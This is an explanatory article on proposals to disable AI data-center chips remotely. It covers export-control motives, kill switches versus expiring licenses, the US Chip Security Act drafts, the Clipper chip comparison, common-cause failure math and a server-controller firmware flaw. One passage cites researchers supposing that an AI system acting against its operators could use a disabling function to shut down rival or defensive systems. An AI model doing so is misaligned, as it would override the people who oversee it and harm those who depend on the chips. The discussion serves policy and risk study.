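# Could AI Data Centers Be Switched Off All at Once? Remote Disabling of AI Chips as a Systemic Risk

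## What does it mean to disable AI chips remotely?

Remote disabling of AI chips means that someone other than the operator can stop or slow the chips from a distance. Interest in this power comes mainly from the smuggling of advanced chips past export controls, and from some people who study the risks of AI and want a way to halt dangerous development quickly. So far the designs are mostly proposals. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, rejected them as single points of failure.

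### The chips and who controls them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI uses most, multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), which is descended from the chips that draw images in video games. Operators mount several accelerators in each server and link the servers with fast connections so that thousands of chips can work on one model together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware behind a leading model at more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and describes data centers under construction that would hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

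A fleet is all the chips that share a maker, an operator or a control system, so one chip belongs to several fleets at once. For example, an NVIDIA chip in a cloud data center shares a fleet with all the chips of that model NVIDIA has sold, another with all the chips the cloud company runs, and a third with all the chips controlled by the same management server.

Four parties have some control over the software on an AI chip. The chip maker writes the low-level code that starts and runs the chip. The server maker combines AI chips with ordinary processors, network cards and disk controllers, many of which come from other firms and carry their own code. The cloud operator runs the servers and decides when to update them, usually through a management channel, which is the network and software its staff can use to configure thousands of machines. The customer rents time on the servers and runs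 programs on them, normally without access to the layers below.

A chip's maker and its owner share control over its low-level code. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* explains that the maker vouches that an update is genuine and the owner authorizes its installation. So the maker cannot ordinarily change a chip in somebody else's building, and the owner cannot load low-level code that the maker has not approved. Most proposals for remote disabling would shift this balance by letting an outsider's decision take effect whether or not the owner agrees.

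Cloud operators can already cut off their own customers by suspending an account or reducing its allocation of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies this practice as deployable today. The practice does not disable the chips themselves, and it cannot be used against a company that owns its data center.

### Firmware, signing keys and secure boot

The low-level code is called firmware. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. Firmware runs below the operating system, which makes it attractive to attackers. Malicious code at that level can evade ordinary security tools, according to OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* specification.

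Chip makers protect firmware with a signing key, a secret number used to attach a digital signature to a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to forge one. The maker keeps the signing key secret and builds the public key into every chip. In a process called secure boot, the chip checks the firmware's signature at power-on and starts only if the check succeeds. The H100 has secure boot, which relies on keys that NVIDIA fuses onto the GPU during manufacture, according to Ansari. The H100 can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about its own identity and software that others can check.

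A firmware signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the code, so an attacker could install an old version that is genuine but vulnerable. Rollback protection prevents this by having the chip store a version number that can only go up and reject firmware with a lower one. However, if the newest version turns out to be faulty, the owner may be unable to return to the last one that worked.

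Engineers developed these features largely to protect a chip's owner from intruders. Proposals for outside control reuse them in a setting where, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the users themselves could be the attackers. Much of the difficulty comes from this change, because the owner has physical possession of the chip, plenty of time and perhaps a great deal of money.

### From a slow chip to a dead one

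"Disabling" covers several outcomes, and the differences between them decide how bad a mistake would be.

The mildest form of disabling is throttling, or slowing the chip down. One design from the research organization RAND, which Ansari summarizes, would drop a GPU to 1 percent of its computing performance. A narrower version could restrict only one function, such as moving data to and from memory. For a company serving customers, a drop to 1 percent would amount to an outage, but the machine would keep running and could still receive whatever would restore it.

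Remote disabling can also mean halting a chip until it is authorized to run again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits throughout each accelerator, each responsible for a simple but necessary operation. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero. This does not damage the chip, and a new authorization restarts it.

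Bricking is worse because it makes the device unusable. The device can be recovered if someone can rewrite the firmware from a trusted copy, and NIST's guidelines include recovery as a goal alongside preventing and detecting unauthorized changes. Recovery may be slow if a technician has to visit each machine. Permanent bricking means the owner must replace the hardware. Some designs include permanent bricking as a response to tampering, in which a chip that detects a physical intrusion would blow microscopic fuses inside itself.

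These categories can overlap. Petrie warns that an attacker might destroy every copy of the key that an authorization scheme uses to produce permissions. The chips would be physically undamaged, but a temporary halt would become permanent because nobody could lift it.

### Why anyone wants outside control

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. The rules are hard to enforce because officials lose sight of chips once they leave the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown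 University research center, reports that chips are indisputably reaching unauthorized countries but that the volume is unknown. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, and a House committee approved a chip-tracking bill the following week, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

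Much of the debate about building enforcement into the chip itself goes back to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, it held a current operating license from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS argued that most of the necessary technology was already in commercial use. Apple's iPhones block unauthorized applications by similar means, and Google remotely checks that its data-center chips are uncompromised. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the security strong enough. It also argued that controls on the chip could make export rules less sweeping, since a government that can restrict a particular user has less reason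 to ban sales to a whole region.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes chips for use in international agreements. The chips would let several countries verify and automatically enforce shared rules on AI, and their designs would be open source so that no party has to trust another's engineers.

Remote disabling could also be used in an emergency. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. Governments might then want to stop such work everywhere, quickly. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines limits on computation with chip licenses and registries.

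Anti-smuggling measures only need to disable particular chips, and stopping the rest would be an accident. An emergency halt has to disable nearly all chips at about the same time, or the dangerous work moves to whichever chips still run. The wide, simultaneous shutdown that critics fear is therefore close to what an emergency halt is meant to do.

Legislators have so far moved further on tracking chips than on disabling them. In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, planned a bill with rules for locating chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export license. Foster later cosponsored the Chip Security Act, but the methods it lists only check on chips. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, company certifications and location checks by network signal, though it also lets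 the Secretary of Commerce accept other mechanisms. Congress was still considering the act for the annual defense bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

### Three families of design

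The designs fall into three types. A kill switch, or remote disable, stops a chip when an outside authority sends a command. An expiring license is a signed permission to compute for a limited time or amount of work, after which the chip slows or stops unless the authority renews it. This is different from the export license a government grants to a seller. Intel already sells something similar to an expiring license through its On Demand program, in which customers buy licenses that unlock certain features of a processor. A verification-only design reports facts about a chip, such as its location, but cannot stop it. NVIDIA's optional fleet-monitoring service is a commercial example. It sends performance data to an outside cloud service and, according to Converge Digest, cannot change how the GPUs are configured.

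| Family | Who acts | What the chip does when contact is lost | What a thief of the key gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | The authority, by sending a stop command | Keeps working, because no command can arrive | The power to stop every chip that accepts the key |
| Expiring license | The authority, by declining to renew; the chip then stops or slows itself | Works until the license runs out, then stops or slows | Unlimited licenses, so chips run without the authority's consent |
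| Verification-only | Nobody acts on the chip; outsiders read its signed reports | Keeps working, while the outsiders see only silence | False reports, such as a chip that appears to be in another country |

The column on lost contact shows whether each design is fail-open, meaning the chip keeps running, or fail-closed, meaning it stops. This difference explains why many proposals favor licenses. As Petrie points out, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler can defeat a simple kill switch by unplugging a cable, while an honest data center stays connected and reachable, so the switch works best against the operators who least need stopping. With a license, the smuggler has to keep getting renewals, but legitimate operators depend on those renewals too.

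A verification-only system also needs a way to interpret a chip's failure to reply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a chip replies too slowly to rule out its being in a forbidden country, regulators could assume that it is in one. The chip keeps running either way, and any consequences come from people, who might carry out an inspection or refuse to sell more chips.

Real proposals sometimes mix the three families. Under "region locking", which Ansari describes, a chip would lose functions if nobody could verify its location. This combines verification with something very like an expiring license. Any of the three may also be used on a chip whose firmware is controlled with the maker's own signing key. The table leaves out that key, which is a separate secret with its own dangers.

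### Correlated failure

The objection to remote disabling is that it would create a new source of correlated failure, in which many units fail together from one shared cause. Light bulbs in different houses burn out one at a time for separate reasons, and a neighbor can usually lend a spare, but a power cut darkens every house at once.

If a data center has 10,000 chips, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of order on a given day, and the faults are unrelated, about ten chips are down on a typical day. The operator will practically never see fifty down at once. If one shared cause instead has the same daily chance of disabling all 10,000 chips together, the average loss is still ten chips a day, but the data center would typically run normally for years and then lose every chip on the same day. A small stock of spares would cover the unrelated faults but not the shared one.

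## Who says a kill switch would endanger everyone, and what is the argument?

David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, made the best-known case against remote disabling in an August 2025 post. He rejected kill switches as single points of failure, meaning parts whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. Reber holds that good security comes from "defense in depth", or layering safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still meets the others. An attacker who gains control of a kill switch has no further layers to get through. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

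Luke O'Grady of the US-based Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made a similar case against the Chip Security Act. He fears that a mechanism meant for smuggled chips would give attackers a way into legally owned chips too. He adds that people could die if the chips were running safety equipment, health care or critical infrastructure without a proper backup.

Some people who want governments to oversee AI chips share part of this worry. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) that overseeing chips is a promising way to govern AI, partly because so few companies can make them. But they warn that attackers, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could abuse the ability to disable chips remotely.

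These critics do not lay out their reasoning step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. To work on smuggled or misused chips, the disabling function must exist on every chip, including those of lawful owners.
2. Somebody must hold the power to trigger it.
3. That holder may lose the power to a thief, misuse it, come under a legal order to use it, or trigger it by mistake.
4. Chips that share the function then stop together.
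5. The harm from such a shutdown outweighs the good the function does.

Supporters of chip controls disagree with different steps, depending on which kind of control they want.

### Why lawful owners would have the function too

Smuggled chips are usually sold lawfully first, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS described. A chip maker cannot tell at the factory which chips will be smuggled, so it has to build the function into all of them or accept that some smuggled chips will lack it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. To be able to disable those chips, makers would have needed the function on every chip of the same types sold through the same channels.

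Supporters can narrow this step by proposing a law that covers only exported chips and lets a regulator ask for more in regions where smuggling is common. O'Grady objects that companies sell the same semiconductors in the United States and allied countries. His point is more about manufacturing than law, because a maker with one design for the world market may ship the same circuits to everybody and leave the function switched off at home. That is safer than having the function in use, but an attacker might still find a way to switch it on.

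Narrowing the control also weakens it. If chips in one country are exempt, a smuggler can buy them there. An emergency halt has to reach nearly all chips, so anyone who wants one must accept almost all of the first step in the critics' argument.

### Who would hold the power, and what could go wrong

One step in the argument is that someone has the power to stop the chips. The holder of that power could be the chip maker, a regulator, or several bodies that must act together. A kill switch gives someone this power by definition, and an expiring license nearly does, since somebody decides whether to renew it. People who want only location checks reject this step because their design gives nobody that power.

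Reber and O'Grady stress theft and intrusion. Reber calls built-in switches a gift to hackers, and attackers have already used a vendor's own controls against its customers, as they did with Viasat's satellite modems in 2022. Officials could also misuse a switch without any break-in. One who can stop chips to punish smuggling could threaten to stop them during a trade dispute. A company could also be legally forced to stop its customers' chips, because it must obey the courts and government of its home country whatever it has promised customers abroad. Reber and O'Grady say little about plain mistakes, such as someone entering the wrong list of serial numbers.

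Sastry, Heim and colleagues raise the most speculative possibility, that an AI system could abuse the power to disable chips. A system that could break into computers might use a disabling function to shut down the chips that run a rival system or a defensive one. The function would then help the kind of system that an emergency halt is supposed to stop.

Chip makers can usually repair a security flaw once they know about it. Reber's example is Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018 and governments and industry worked together to fix. If the law required a disabling function, however, the maker could correct errors in its code but could not legally remove the function. O'Grady adds that older chips could keep old vulnerabilities after the government updates its requirements, leaving security teams with more outdated equipment to protect.

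Most supporters would accept that this could happen, but they dispute how likely it is. CNAS thought that leading firms could make on-chip security strong enough within a few years, and several key holders could share the power to disable chips, so that stealing one key would not be enough. But nobody has run a disabling system on a large fleet of AI chips, so neither side can say how often one would fail.

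Reber objects in part to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and he writes that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. This objection would not apply to a function that Congress wrote into law, because the function would be public. But a thief with the right key could still stop the chips, whether or not their owners knew about the function.

### Would the chips stop together?

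O'Grady writes that malicious actors could make all US-manufactured semiconductors useless, which is much too broad because the bill he is criticizing covers only certain classes of advanced chips. Reber's list of places that use NVIDIA GPUs is also broad, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles. That list would matter if somebody proposed kill switches for every GPU, but the current proposals in Congress concern data-center chips.

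Even among data-center chips, the number that stop together depends on how many accept the same command and how many an attacker can reach. If a million chips accept one key, a thief who steals it could stop any of them that are online. If the maker divides the chips evenly among twenty independent keys, one theft exposes 50,000. A flaw in code that all the chips share could still affect the whole million.

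Supporters of an emergency halt accept this step, since they want the chips to stop together, and have to argue about the others.

### Is the harm worse than the good?

Reber warns of irreparable harm to American economic and national security interests. O'Grady lists drawbacks that would arise even if nobody attacked the kill switch. Extra components would use power and cause a small slowdown, which matters when a company is training a model on thousands of chips. Foreign buyers might also turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

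These drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefit of a kill switch, which depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch smugglers, location checks might achieve much of that without an off function, and a kill switch would then add a lot of danger for little extra enforcement. But someone who expects a leading laboratory to build an AI system capable of killing very large numbers of people may find even a long outage at every data center acceptable by comparison. The disagreement is mainly about how likely such an emergency is and whether the switch would still work when needed, since a determined operator with months to prepare might have removed it by then.

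NVIDIA's commercial interest also affects how to read its claims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chip companies profit from each sale wherever the chip ends up. There is also some reason to doubt the industry's claims about feasibility. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) retells an interview in which Foster recalled NVIDIA's representatives responding to tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

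Foster's account covers tracking, not whether a stolen key could stop a data center. Any such danger would be the same if NVIDIA had no money at stake.

### How far does the Clipper chip comparison hold?

Reber and O'Grady both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt voice and data communications. The chip attached a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field to each conversation. Two government agencies each held half of the secret for every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves, read the field and recover the key to the conversation. The government promised that the system was secure, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in it. Clipper never became popular with buyers, and O'Grady counts only one commercial phone that included it.

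O'Grady says the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the government's backdoor, but Blaze's own paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), describes a flaw that let users evade the backdoor, not one that let outsiders take it over. A user could attach a false access field that the receiving chip would accept as genuine, which kept the encryption working but locked the government out. As a precedent for AI chips, this suggests that smugglers may find ways around a mandated function. That is a real objection, but it is different from the fear that an attacker would use the function against lawful owners.

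The comparison is stronger in other respects. In both cases a government wants a special power built into a product that ordinary customers buy, and that power depends on secrets that somebody must guard. Stealing both halves of the Clipper secrets would have let a thief decrypt any user's intercepted calls, just as stealing the key to a kill switch would let a thief stop any chip that obeyed it.

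The two thefts would do different damage, however. Clipper was a decryption backdoor and had no off function. An eavesdropper could have listened for years without the victim noticing, and the conversations could not have been made private again. The owner of a disabled data center would notice at once and could often get the chips running again. But an eavesdropper would have had to intercept each call, whereas an attacker could send a stop command to a whole fleet, so the kill switch looks worse than Clipper on the narrow question of harming many victims at once.

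The Action Fund rejects the comparison with Clipper for the Chip Security Act. It is defending location checks that time how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. It argues that these checks could come in a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware. The checks could not read what a chip was computing, while Clipper was designed to let the government read messages. Companies would also run the checks openly, while Clipper used secret algorithms. These are good reasons to think location checks are unlike Clipper, but they do not make a kill switch any safer.

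### What would the Chip Security Act allow?

NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Action Fund replies that it doesn't want those things either, and that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms." O'Grady, by contrast, says that US manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch on the products they sell. The Action Fund and O'Grady disagree partly because they were discussing different drafts.

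O'Grady was mainly discussing the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The Action Fund quotes a clause that is not in Cotton's bill, but nearly the same wording appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga offered to the annual defense bill on June 28, 2026.

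| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification on chips before export, within 180 days | A way to verify that exported chips have not gone astray, within one year |
| Study of altering smuggled chips | Yes | No, though Commerce may study any other method it thinks appropriate |
| Further mechanisms after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
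| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing directs Commerce to require them |
| Chips inside the United States | No specific clause; the duties concern exports | Nothing directs Commerce to apply the rules to them |

Cotton's bill gave O'Grady's fear some basis. It directed the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include throttling them as well as shutting them off. If Commerce judged a method appropriate, it had to require that method on all covered chips before export, without another vote in Congress. Although the study concerned smuggled chips, the rule would have applied to lawful buyers abroad too, as the first step of the critics' argument assumes. But the bill also required the departments to consider whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities, so a kill switch was possible but far from certain.

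Huizenga's amendment is much more cautious. It removes the study of modifying smuggled chips and makes Commerce prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk when it designs further requirements. It also states that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a device work only in approved places.

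The clause is a rule of construction, which tells courts and officials how to read the rest of the law. Because of it, nobody could use the section to argue that the Secretary of Commerce must require kill switches, but it does not forbid the Secretary to require them. The same list preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws, and a separate passage lets the Secretary add "enhanced" mechanisms later. An administration that wanted kill switches might claim that these provisions allowed it to require them.

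Such a claim would be a stretch, because the mechanisms in Huizenga's text are meant to show whether a chip has been diverted, and switching the chip off would not show this. Commerce would also have to set aside the concern for cybersecurity expressed throughout the section. The Action Fund is right that the text does not require a kill switch, but wrong that it forbids one. Adding a sentence that begins "The Secretary may not require" would settle the matter.

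The exemption for chips inside the United States is phrased the same way, so it is also weaker than a prohibition. If Commerce followed it, the rules would cover lawful owners in allied countries but not American data centers.

Huizenga's amendment appears to have gone no further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an earlier version of the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. But the Rules Committee, which decides what the full House may vote on, allowed more than 300 amendments to the defense bill and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News's *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments for the floor, and the entry under Huizenga's name is about sharing military technology with Australia and Britain.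 The House passed its defense bill in July, mainly on party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

The Act had a second route through the Senate, as part of the defense bill. In July senators planned to include it and two other chip export bills in a package of changes to the defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Democrats then voted against opening debate because they opposed the Iran war and the cost of the bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

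Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the three bills, and they expected to release the defense package within days. Until they do, the public will not know whether the final text keeps, strengthens or drops Huizenga's clause on kill switches.

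### The same worry in China

On July 31, 2025, less than a week before Reber's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions on exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents but published no technical evidence that the H20 had such functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors.

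Reber was therefore writing for at least two audiences. He was telling American lawmakers not to require kill switches, and he was telling customers, including Chinese ones, that NVIDIA had not already installed them.

China's complaint is a version of the critics' third step, but it concerns a different party. Reber and O'Grady worry mostly about somebody who takes the power from its rightful holder, whereas a data center in China has reason to fear the rightful holder, since the US government could order an American company to use the switch. Stronger protection for the key would not reassure such a customer and might make things worse, because it would make American control more dependable. Some friendlier governments might feel the same, and O'Grady expects concerns about data sovereignty to make American chips less attractive abroad. China has continued to object, denouncing the three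 chip bills as a threat to global supply chains when the Senate moved to add them to its defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

In a 2026 survey that sorts hardware controls by feasibility, Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling to be political. That fits the Chinese case, since better engineering would not persuade Beijing to accept an American off switch. But theft, faulty code and mistaken commands would still be problems even if every government trusted the holder of the key.

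## How could one failure reach every chip, and do today's fleets already carry that risk?

A theft, a bug or a mistaken command endangers a whole fleet only if it affects something that many chips depend on. Data centers have several such shared dependencies, mostly for good reasons. One signing key lets a maker vouch for a million chips, and one management server lets a technician repair a thousand machines remotely, but a single event affecting either one could stop all the hardware that depends on it.

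### The shared points

| Shared point | How one event reaches many chips | Does it need an attacker? | Do today's fleets have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Chips accept any firmware the key has signed, including firmware that stops them | Usually, though a holder can also lose a key by accident | Yes |
| Update service | It sends the same file to every machine | No, a faulty update is enough | Yes |
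| Command or license server | Chips obey its orders or need its permission to continue | No, a wrong order is enough, and so is an outage if chips need permission | Yes, within single clouds and for some licensed products |
| Insider | Somebody with legitimate access misuses a key or server | The insider is the attacker, unless the act is a mistake | Yes |
| Court or government order | The company that controls the chips has to obey | No | Yes, for cloud accounts and makers' updates |
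| Defect in common code | Every chip that runs the code has the same fault | Not if normal use triggers it; yes if it is a security hole | Yes |

All six can go wrong without an attacker, so keeping intruders out solves only part of the problem. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, for example, did not involve a hacker.

A stolen signing key is most dangerous when the thief also controls the update service. A thief who has only the key can make harmful firmware look genuine but still has to get it onto the chips, while an intruder who controls only the update service can deliver only files that the maker has signed. An insider may get around both obstacles. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warns that somebody could steal the maker's key or get an employee to build a backdoor into the official firmware. A company acting under a government order already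 holds the key and runs the update service.

NVIDIA already uses license servers for products that let several virtual machines share a GPU, mainly for office desktops and professional graphics. According to its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, each virtual machine in many of these setups fetches a license over the network when it starts. A machine that fails to get one runs at full speed at first and slows down after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU for general computing, stops working.

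An outage of that license server would do limited damage. A machine that already has a license keeps it until it shuts down, and customers can run the server themselves, so one customer's outage need not affect another. The scheme also doesn't apply to the large groups of chips that train AI models. But it shows that a missing permission can stop a GPU even when nothing is wrong with the hardware.

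### What a shared path does to the odds

Suppose there are 100 data centers, and each has a 1% chance every year of going down for some reason of its own, such as a fire. On average, one goes down each year. The chance that all 100 go down in the same year is 0.01^100, or 10^-200, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose all 100 data centers share a path, such as an update service, that has a 0.1% chance each year of failing and taking them all down. In 999 years out of 1,000, the average loss is still one data center, and in the remaining year it is 100. The overall average is therefore 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1 data centers a year.

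| | Separate causes only | Separate causes plus the shared path |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost per year | 1 | About 1.1 |
| Chance of losing ten or more in a year | About 1 in 13 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing all 100 in a year | 10^-200 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The average loss rises by only 10%, but the chance of a total shutdown over thirty years rises from practically zero to about 3%. An operator who looked only at the average would set aside a little more money for repairs and miss the risk of a total shutdown.

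The average also counts 100 data centers lost in one year the same as one lost in each of 100 years. That is wrong if customers of a failed data center can usually move their work to another one, because they couldn't do so after a total shutdown. If harm grows with the square of the number lost, losing ten together is 100 times as bad as losing one, and the shared path raises the expected yearly harm from about 2 units to about 12. The squaring is only an illustration, but any rule under which harm grows faster than the number lost would also make the shared path worse than the average suggests.

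The 10^-200 figure doesn't describe real data centers, because it assumes that they have nothing in common. If some event already had a one-in-a-million chance each year of stopping all of them, it would account for almost all the risk of a total shutdown. The 0.1% is also invented. The example shows only that a shared path can cause a small share of ordinary losses but nearly all total ones.

### The beta-factor

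Engineers who design backup systems have dealt for decades with common cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components. These failures matter so much because they defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spare components in case one breaks. Rausand and Lundteigen's university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them and date the first guideline on modeling them to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

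The usual measure is the beta-factor, the share of failures that have a common cause. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) found 20 versions of the beta-factor model in the literature and describes the model as the most widely adopted approach in the nuclear, railway and process industries.

In the example above, each data center has a 1% chance of failing by itself and a 0.1% chance of failing through the shared path, so its beta-factor is 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9%. Suppose a company keeps a second data center as a backup. If every failure were independent, the company would lose both in the same year about once in 8,300 years. With a beta-factor of 9%, it loses both about once in 900 years. Adding more backups hardly helps, because the shared path would still take all of them down about once in 1,000 years.

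The simple model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, but many real common causes disable only some of them. More elaborate models give a separate probability to losing each possible number of components. A model of AI chips would need something similar because each chip belongs to several fleets. A defect in NVIDIA's firmware and a mistake by one cloud company's staff would stop different but overlapping sets of chips.

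The beta-factor is hard to estimate. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, engineers answer a checklist about a system's design and operation, then convert the score into a beta-factor. Govardhan Rao criticizes the checklist for reflecting old technology and often giving estimates that are too high. The thesis also compares the standard's recommended defenses with historical railway safety data. The standard emphasizes good design, but most of the common-cause failures in the data came from how people ran the equipment.

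Railway signals are very different from AI chips, so this is only a hint. Most of the technical writing on disabling chips covers design, such as circuits, keys and tamper resistance. If chips are like railways, more of the danger lies in routine work, such as renewing licenses, replacing broken servers and approving updates.

Nobody has published a beta-factor for AI data centers, and a good safety record would be little help in estimating one. A fleet with the shared path in the example has a 99% chance of going ten years without a total shutdown, and a fleet without the path would almost certainly have the same record.

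### Does the risk exist already?

A supporter of chip controls can reply that data centers already depend on shared points, and that one more would change little. Firmware gives this argument considerable support. An H100 already starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Petrie proposes a licensing system that the maker could add to chips already sold by updating their firmware, without changing the hardware. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

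If Petrie is right, anyone who can sign a chip's firmware could already write a version that stops the chip from computing. NVIDIA set a partial precedent in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks a licensing system would probably be simpler to build than that restriction, because it would not have to tell one kind of work from another. So the power to stop AI chips through their firmware probably exists already, even without a mandated disabling function.

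The chips' main protection today is that owners decide when to install new firmware. They can test an update on a few servers or wait to see whether other companies have trouble with it. An attacker with the signing key would need to fool many owners or break into many update systems before anyone raised the alarm.

Central control software carries a similar risk inside each cloud. A large cloud company uses it to start, stop and move work across its data centers. A mistake in that software could stop much of the company's fleet, though other companies' clouds would keep running.

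### The flaw in server controllers

Servers offer the clearest evidence that remote bricking does not depend on any governance feature. Most contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main circuit board that staff use to restart, repair and update the server remotely, even when the operating system has crashed. Many server makers buy their BMC firmware, MegaRAC, from the same supplier, American Megatrends (AMI). TechSpot lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei and NVIDIA among the companies whose devices include AMI's firmware.

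In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) that could give a remote attacker control of a server without valid credentials. It received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers could use it to install malicious software or brick components on the circuit board. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* also lists permanent physical damage and endless restarts that operators could not stop without going to the machines.

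On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, citing evidence of active exploitation (CISA, 2025). According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw ever added. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for applying the vendor's fix or, if there was none, for stopping use of the product.

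CISA confirmed in its notice that attackers used the flaw but did not say what they did with it, and Eclypsium does not describe any data center that lost its servers this way. Eclypsium also sells protection against such flaws and uses dramatic language (it calls one scenario "nightmare fuel"). The evidence therefore shows that remote bricking was possible, but not that anyone tried to brick a fleet.

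An attack of this kind would disable the servers but might leave the AI chips inside them unharmed. Customers would hardly notice during the outage whether the chips had survived, but it would matter to the owner, because moving working chips into new servers costs much less than buying new chips.

Eclypsium had found related flaws in the same firmware before. Its 2023 *BMC&C* points out that data centers usually standardize on one hardware configuration, so thousands of machines can have the same weakness. A cloud company's backup data centers in other regions may have it as well. This is the beta-factor problem again, because the backup can fail from the same cause as the original. Repair could also be slow, since removing malicious firmware from some vendors' controllers takes specialized tools and even soldering.

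Eclypsium found the 2023 flaws by studying AMI source code that criminals had stolen from Gigabyte, a maker of servers and circuit boards, and posted online. The break-in at that one AMI customer exposed code that many of its competitors also used. AMI worked with Eclypsium to fix those flaws, but the 2025 flaw resembles one of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*.

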